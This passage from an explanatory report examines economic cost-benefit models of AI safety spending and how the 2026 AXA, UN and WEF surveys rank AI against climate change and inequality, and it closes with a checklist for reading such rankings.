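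For his main results, Jones assumed a 1% risk that arrives after ten years. He also assumed that safety work could remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The table shows the best level of spending in the model.

| Assumptions | Best spending, share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
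| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5% |

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions. With no weight on future generations, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. It was zero in a third of them, where the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. Gilson (2026) puts 1% of US GDP at more than $310 billion a year, over 80 times our estimate of what the world spends on AI safety.

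These percentages are hard to reconcile with Jones's simpler argument. In the main case, ten years of spending cost about $134,000 a person and lower the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model appears to count the cost of only one of those ten years. If we count all ten, even the first dollars spent return only about 40 cents each in lives saved, so the best level of spending in the main case is zero. The simulations have the same problem, so their results are probably much too high.

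The simpler argument still holds. In his slides *A.I. & Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) says it is easy to justify spending $100 billion a year, a third of 1% of US GDP, on reducing AI risk. Over 20 years that costs each American about $5,900, so it pays for itself if it lowers everyone's risk of death by 0.06 percentage points. If the risk over those 20 years is 1%, the programme has to remove 6% of it. If the risk is instead based on the superforecasters' 45 million expected deaths, spread evenly to 2100, the programme would have to remove about 40%.

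We can also combine Jones's value of life with the logarithmic returns behind the scores. If doubling the effort removes 1% of the risk, the best yearly budget is 1.44% of the expected yearly loss (1% ÷ ln 2). About 4% of the world's people are American, so the experts' forecast implies 177,000 expected American deaths a year:

1.44% × 177,000 × $10 million ≈ $26 billion

Using the superforecasters' forecast, the figure is $3.6 billion, roughly what the world already spends. If doubling spending removed 10% of the risk instead of 1%, the experts' figure would rise to about $260 billion, close to Jones's 1% of GDP. The effectiveness of spending therefore matters as much as the size of the risk, and researchers know even less about effectiveness. Counting lives outside the United States would raise all these amounts.

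### How much risk AI's benefits could justify

Jones had earlier studied whether to develop advanced AI at all. In his thought experiment, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. If every doubling of income is worth as much as the last (logarithmic utility), people should accept a risk of up to 33%. If extra income loses its value faster than that, the acceptable risk drops to 2% or less, because people who are already comfortable gain more from extra years of life than from buying more things.

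The answer changes again if AI also cures diseases. If AI halved the death rate, even people who value extra income very little would accept an extinction risk of about 25%, because they care about their total risk of dying, whether from cancer or from AI. This reasoning treats extinction as many individual deaths and gives no weight to future generations. Stanford GSB's *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise* (2024) reports Jones's caution that none of his results are predictions or recommendations.

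Even people who are willing to accept some risk from AI have reason to reduce it. Someone who would take a 2% risk to get AI's benefits would prefer to get the same benefits at a 1% risk.

### The same test for climate change

Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, make a comparable estimate for climate change. They assume a 0.4% chance each year of a climate catastrophe that permanently cuts consumption by 20% on average. Society should then be willing to give up 4.8% of its consumption every year, forever, to remove that risk. The figure rises to 18% if people are more averse to large losses. Martin and Pindyck put the cost of averting the catastrophe at 4% of consumption.

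The 4.8% is close to the 5% of GDP that Jones suggests for AI, although his payments stop after 20 years. Each figure is the most that would be worth paying to remove the whole risk. Martin and Pindyck's figure covers only a climate catastrophe, so including the gradual damage from warming would raise it. On these figures, AI does not clearly deserve a larger share of national income than climate change.

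### Why catastrophes can't be assessed one at a time

Martin and Pindyck show that a government shouldn't necessarily pay for both projects, even if each is worth its cost when assessed separately.

Suppose two future disasters are certain, and each will halve people's income. Averting either one costs 35% of income, both now and later. Wellbeing in each period is −1 ÷ income, so a loss hurts more when people are already poor.

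| Disasters averted | Income now | Income later | Total wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Averting either of the two disasters costs 35% of income. If the government averts only one, doing so is worth 40% of income. But once it has averted one, people will be richer in the future, so averting the other is worth only 33%. The best choice is to avert one and accept the other.

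For several catastrophes, Martin and Pindyck derive a selection rule. Let *w* be the share of consumption that averting a catastrophe is worth, *τ* the share it costs, and *η* a number above 1 for how strongly people dislike large losses. They convert both shares into effects on wellbeing:

*B* = (1 − *w*)^(1−*η*) − 1

*K* = (1 − *τ*)^(1−*η*) − 1

The best set of projects is the one with the highest value of:

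(1 + the sum of the *B*s) ÷ (the product of all the (1 + *K*)s)

The benefits of averting several catastrophes add, but the costs multiply, because each new project takes a share of consumption from people whom earlier projects have already made poorer. In one example, averting catastrophe X is worth half of consumption and costs a third (*B* = 1, *K* = 0.5). Averting either Y or Z is worth 37.5% and costs 20% (*B* = 0.6, *K* = 0.25).

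| Catastrophes averted | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.00 |
| X | 2 ÷ 1.5 | 1.33 |
| X, Y and Z | 3.2 ÷ 2.34 | 1.37 |
| Y and Z | 2.2 ÷ 1.56 | 1.41 |

X is the best single project, but it isn't in the best set of projects. A government that chose the most valuable project first and then considered the others would therefore miss the best set. To find that set among *N* possible projects, it may have to compare as many as 2^*N* combinations.

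Using figures they call rough, Martin and Pindyck applied the rule to seven real dangers, none of which was AI. For each of the seven, the benefit of averting it exceeded the cost. With moderate aversion to large losses (*η* = 2), the best set to avert left out earthquakes and climate change. With stronger aversion (*η* = 4), it included climate change but left out bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes.

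Human extinction doesn't fit their formula. If wellbeing is −1 ÷ income, an income of zero is infinitely bad, and society should pay almost everything it has to avoid even a tiny chance of it. Jones avoids this result by giving each life a finite value. Extinction also changes how the projects interact. A disaster that leaves survivors poorer makes averting the next one more valuable, whereas extinction from AI would leave nobody to benefit from a cooler climate. This effect is small, because a 3% chance of extinction lowers the value of climate policy by at most 3%.

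The interaction between projects matters only when spending is large compared with the economy, as when a government considers spending 5% of GDP on AI and another 4% on climate change. A donor choosing between an AI safety group and a climate charity can ignore it.

### When costs and benefits should overrule the scores

Where researchers have measured what a policy costs and achieves, we should trust that evidence over a problem's score. If saving a life costs $10,000 and adds 40 healthy years, the Center's 12 policies would score about 21. Like the child health charities that 80,000 Hours cites, they score higher than AI when we count only people living this century. A donor who cares only about those people therefore has more reason to fund tuberculosis treatment than AI safety. If we include future generations, AI scores higher than the 12 policies.

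Cost-benefit analysis can also show whether a policy is worth doing at all, which the scores can't. A carbon tax that returns $2 in benefits for every dollar of cost is worth having wherever climate change ranks.

Cost-benefit analysis can't rank AI research with any confidence until someone can estimate how much a particular programme lowers the risk. Until then, a benefit-cost ratio for AI is the guess about tractability in another form. Discounting at 8% a year also reduces almost any harm to future generations to nearly zero.

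Standard cost-benefit analysis is also a poor test for inequality because it values a dollar equally, whoever receives it. If a government takes $100 from a rich person and, after administrative costs, gives $95 to a poor one, the benefit-cost ratio is 0.95 and the policy fails. With logarithmic utility, a dollar is worth ten times as much to the poor person if the rich one earns ten times as much, so the ratio becomes 9.5. Anyone who uses a cost-benefit ranking to compare AI with inequality should therefore first check whether it gives extra weight to the incomes of the poor.

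## Reading surveys and official reports that rank global risks

News stories about whether AI is a bigger threat than climate change often rely on opinion surveys. In three large surveys published in 2026, AI ranked anywhere from 1st to 30th.

### Three surveys and three orders

The French insurer AXA has surveyed people about emerging risks every year since 2014. For its *Future Risks Report* (2026), the polling company Ipsos questioned 4,345 experts in 62 countries and regions, and 24,000 members of the public in 19 countries. According to L'ADN's *Quels risques menaceront nos sociétés dans les 5 à 10 prochaines années* (2026), each person ranked five risks out of 20 by their potential impact over the next five to ten years. The experts put "AI and big data" first, up from fourth in 2025, and climate change second. The public kept climate change first and moved AI from seventh to second.

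The United Nations surveyed about 1,300 people in 155 countries for the second edition of its Global Risk Report. Respondents from government, business, research, civil society and international organisations rated 28 risks. Failure to act on climate change ranked as the most important. The Indian newspaper Sakal reports that rising inequality came fifth and AI eleventh. In the first edition, the United Nations (2024) measured importance by combining how likely and how severe respondents thought each risk was.

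The World Economic Forum, which organises the yearly meeting of business and political leaders in Davos, asked only about severity in the survey for its *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026). In the survey, 1,105 people scored some or all of 33 risks from 1 to 7, once for the next two years and once for the next ten, and the Forum averaged the scores. AI ranked 30th over two years and 5th over ten, according to the Forum's press release, and inequality ranked 7th over both periods. Climate change had no single entry, but its closest equivalent, extreme weather, ranked 4th over two years and 1st over ten, according to *Extreme weather events take the top spot on global risks in 2036*.

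| | AXA | United Nations | World Economic Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of the survey | 14 May to 24 June 2026 | 19 February to 24 April 2026 | 12 August to 22 September 2025 |
| Task | Rank five of 20 risks by potential impact | Rate 28 risks for likelihood and severity | Rate 33 risks for severity |
| AI | 1st (experts), 2nd (public) | 11th | 30th (two years), 5th (ten years) |
| Climate change | 2nd (experts), 1st (public) | 1st | 4th and 1st (extreme weather) |
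| Inequality | No separate entry | 5th | 7th and 7th |

### Who counts as an expert

According to L'ADN, 89% of AXA's experts came from AXA and the rest from its professional networks. People in insurance know a lot about what storms and cyberattacks cost, but few of them will have studied how an AI system might escape human control, or whether inequality shortens lives. Surveying 4,345 people doesn't solve this. A sample that size would have a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points for a result of 50%, but only if AXA had picked people at random from all the world's risk experts instead of surveying mostly its own staff.

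The United Nations and the Forum asked a wider mix of people, but a trade official who fills in either survey has to rate pandemics, debt crises and AI, and may know little about some of them. The specialists in MIT's Delphi study considered only risks from AI, so their answers can't show how AI compares with climate change.

AXA's public sample is representative of each country, so it is better evidence of what ordinary people think. But a risk can rank first without most people choosing it. Even among people aged 65 or over, who worry more about the climate, only 18% put climate change first, compared with 13% of those under 45.

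The order also varies by country. AXA's European experts put geopolitical instability first, climate change second and AI third. Libero Quotidiano's *Future Risks Report 2026* (2026) reports that AI came third among experts in Italy and ninth among the public there. El Español's *Los riesgos ligados a la IA y el cambio climático* (2026) puts AI eighth among the Spanish public. A worldwide ranking therefore depends partly on how many respondents come from each country.

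### What the respondents had to judge

AXA's survey is about *emerging* risks, a description that suits AI better than climate change, which scientists have warned about for decades. Respondents could also choose only five risks, so if everyone considered climate change the sixth most serious, it would receive no votes. Brice Teinturier, a director at Ipsos, pointed out at the report's launch that respondents had to choose between their worries, so ranking climate change second doesn't mean they have stopped worrying about it.

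The United Nations' measure favours problems that already exist, because likelihood makes up half of it. In 2024, 70% of respondents thought that failure to act on climate change was already doing significant harm to a substantial part of humanity, and more than 70% thought the same of inequality. For AI, the most common view was that such harm would come later, with 42% expecting it between 2025 and 2031. Someone who expects AI to do great harm in the 2030s could reasonably give these answers and still think AI is the largest problem of the century.

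Rating scales also tend to understate extreme outcomes. Human extinction would kill all 8.2 billion people, about 22,000 times as many as die each year from heat due to climate change, but the highest score on the Forum's scale is only seven times the lowest. Suppose a tenth of respondents give AI a 7 because they fear extinction, and the rest give it a 3. AI's average would be 3.4, lower than that of a risk everyone scores at 4. The case for ranking AI first depends mostly on very bad outcomes, so average scores are a poor way to test it.

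Ranks can make small differences look large too. In 2024, AI came 17th on the United Nations' list with 31.0 points, and climate change came first with 37.2. A rise of just over 1.3 points, or about 4%, would have lifted AI above the risk then in 11th place. AI's move to 11th by 2026 could therefore reflect a small change in opinion.

One survey can contain several rankings, and journalists don't always say which they mean. A story carried by allAfrica (2026) says that large-scale war "tops their list of fears" and climbed 16 places, but later says that climate inaction was the most important risk. The 16-place rise was in a separate ranking of how soon people expect each risk to do harm (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). In the ranking by importance, war rose six places, to 4th.

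Ranking the risks by preparedness, the measure closest to neglectedness, gives yet another order. In 2024, respondents rated international institutions better prepared for climate change than for any of the other 27 risks. The United Nations combined preparedness with importance to choose 11 "global vulnerabilities". AI was one of them, but climate change and inequality were not, though both ranked in the top five for importance. In 2026, AI came 24th of 28 for preparedness, according to Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026). These results are a better guide than the importance ranking to where extra effort would do the most good, though they measure opinions about institutions and not the money those institutions have.

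### Splitting and merging risks

Survey organisers decide whether to list climate change as one entry or split it into several, such as extreme weather, failed harvests and rising seas. This choice can change the ranking even if no respondent changes their mind.

| Method | One climate entry | Three climate entries |
|---|---|---|
| Each person names the worst risk | Climate change 40, AI 35, inequality 25 | AI 35, inequality 25, extreme weather 20, failed harvests 12, rising seas 8 |
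| Each person scores every risk out of 7 | Climate change 5.6, AI 5.4, inequality 5.0 | Extreme weather 5.8, failed harvests 5.6, rising seas 5.5, AI 5.4, inequality 5.0 |

If a survey asks people to name one risk, splitting climate change into three entries divides its 40 votes, and its best entry drops to third. If people score every risk instead, the split helps climate change, because its three entries take the top three places and push AI from second to fourth.

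The Forum's ten-year list shows the second effect. Extreme weather, biodiversity loss and critical changes to Earth's natural systems take the first three places, natural resource shortages come sixth and pollution comes tenth. Keeping only the highest of these five environmental entries would move AI from fifth to third and inequality from seventh to fourth. But pollution and biodiversity loss also have causes other than climate change. Merging only extreme weather with changes to Earth's systems would put AI fourth and inequality sixth.

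The United Nations' 2026 list has separate entries for climate inaction, pollution, natural disasters and biodiversity loss. Combining them in the same way would lift AI from 11th to 8th. Inequality would stay fifth, because only one environmental entry is above it.

AI's harms are spread over several entries too. Both lists count disinformation and cyberattacks separately from AI, whereas MIT's panel treated them as risks from AI. In the two-year ranking, the Forum's respondents put disinformation second, cyber insecurity sixth and AI 30th. We can't count all disinformation and cyberattacks as AI risks, because people spread lies and broke into computers long before they had AI. But AI's 30th place covers only the risks respondents thought were left after counting those two separately.

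### The period covered and the news at the time

AI's jump from 30th to 5th shows most clearly how much the time period matters. The Forum asked only about severity, and a given AI disaster would be about as bad in 2028 as in 2036. Respondents must have expected more powerful systems by 2036 or considered likelihood without being asked to. Quoting only one of the two ranks can make AI look trivial or urgent.

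A ten-year horizon also leaves out most of the deaths in Bressler's projections and most of the period that the extinction forecasts cover. The period in AXA's survey ends in the mid-2030s as well, so neither survey can be used to test a claim about the whole century.

Recent news also affects survey answers. According to Infobae (2026), AXA warned that events during the survey may have affected the results. Tension in the Middle East was pushing up energy prices, people were worried about Ebola and hantavirus, and Western Europe was having heatwaves. Energy rose to fifth place in the experts' ranking. The survey ended in June, before the fires and droughts of July and August, which might have moved climate change back up the ranking.

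Pandemics show the same pattern over a longer period. In 2020, they replaced climate change as the top risk among AXA's experts. In the United Nations' 2026 survey, pandemics and biological threats fell out of the top ten in every region, although nothing suggests that viruses have become less dangerous. The UN report warns that environmental risks may also have slipped down the list because they are less visible, and that problems that get less attention often lose funding.

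The Forum's respondents answered more than a year before AXA published its results, and AI improved a great deal in between. That progress may partly explain why AI ranked higher in AXA's survey, but the surveys also had different respondents, questions and lists of risks, so nobody can isolate the effect of time.

### RAND's review of the evidence

Governments can also ask researchers to review what is known about each danger. A 2022 law required the US Department of Homeland Security to assess the risk of global catastrophes, and the department gave the work to the research organisation RAND. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024), Willis, Narayanan and colleagues examined six hazards: asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid climate change and AI. They did not examine income inequality. They concluded that the overall risk had been growing and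 would probably keep growing over the next decade.

Researchers can quantify some of the six risks much better than others. Astronomers have found most of the large asteroids that come near Earth, and geologists have dated past supereruptions, so researchers can estimate how often such disasters happen, though much less precisely for volcanoes. Past outbreaks give a rough frequency for natural pandemics but not for engineered ones. Researchers can model how many people a particular nuclear war would kill, but its likelihood is a matter of judgement.

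The risks of climate change are harder to estimate than those of hazards with many past disasters to count, but easier than those of AI. Scientists can project warming and deaths from heat, but not the chance that societies will collapse. AI has caused no catastrophes so far, so researchers can describe how one might happen but have no firm basis for estimating its probability.

Unlike a review such as RAND's, a survey can rank the risks from first to sixth and score AI to one decimal place, but survey respondents have no better evidence about an AI catastrophe than RAND had. RAND's approach is more useful to a government that wants to know which numbers it can rely on, while a survey is better for finding out what people are worried about, and so which policies they might support.

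### A checklist for published rankings

These questions will catch most of the problems:

1. Who answered, and how much do they know about *each* of the risks?
2. Did they judge present harm, likelihood, severity, urgency or preparedness?
3. What does each entry include, and do some problems have several entries?
4. What period does the ranking cover?
5. When did people answer, and what was in the news?
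6. How large are the gaps between the ranks?
7. If a risk has moved, did the list or the group of respondents change too?

If a single organisation drew up the ranking, as with the 80,000 Hours list, it also helps to ask which values and assumptions the order depends on.

We can try the checklist on a Korean headline about AXA's survey, *기후변화보다 AI가 더 위험* ("AI is more dangerous than climate change") (이윤애, 2026). The article accurately reports that AI overtook climate change as the experts' greatest worry, but the headline presents that worry as a fact. The headline also leaves out that the experts were mostly insurance staff and that the public in the same survey disagreed.

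A bigger problem is that a single entry can cover very different risks. Among people who chose AI in AXA's survey, the most common main concern, at 34%, was human rights, bias and the misuse of data, followed by jobs and then decisions that nobody can explain. These are serious harms, but they are very different from the catastrophes that put AI ahead of climate change in expected deaths, so someone could rank AI first in the survey and still think that extinction from AI is impossible.

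AXA also combined AI with big data, which may have drawn votes from people worried mainly about privacy. Energy and biodiversity had their own entries, in fifth and tenth place, and may have taken votes from climate change. Inequality can't be compared with AI, because AXA made it one of three parts of a new entry called social fragmentation, which the experts ranked seventh.

"Overtook" is the weakest part of the claim. Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2025* (2025) refers to 25 risks, five more than in 2026, and L'ADN notes that AXA also changed its group of experts. Those changes could explain some of AI's rise from fourth to first. The Korean article also says climate change had been first for seven years, but pandemics were first in 2020, so climate change can have led for only five years in a row, from 2021 to 2025.

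Many reports about the survey add that only 9% of experts think the authorities are well prepared for AI. That figure covers only the experts who chose AI as one of their five risks, who are probably more worried about it than the other experts. The figure for climate change was 13%, so the experts had little confidence in the authorities on either problem.

A more accurate headline would be "Insurance experts now worry more about AI than about climate change".
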